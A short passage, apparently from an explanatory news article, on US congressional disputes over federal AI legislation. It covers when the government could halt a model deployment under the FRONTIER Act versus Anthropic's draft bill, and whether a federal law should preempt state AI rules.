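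Lawmakers also disagree about when the government may stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let it halt a dangerous deployment, while Anthropic's draft would allow this only if a catastrophe were imminent and a judge ordered it, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Requiring a judge's order protects a company from political pressure but takes time. An agency could act within hours and defend its decision in court later, but the company would lose sales that it might never recover.

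The future of state laws may be the hardest question to settle. Companies want a single set of national rules, and Cimino says some members of Congress will not support a federal bill unless it limits state regulation. Many Democrats refuse to trade state laws for a weaker federal law. If Congress removed the states' reporting rules before it had a working replacement, officials would have even less information about a new incident than they had about the last one.
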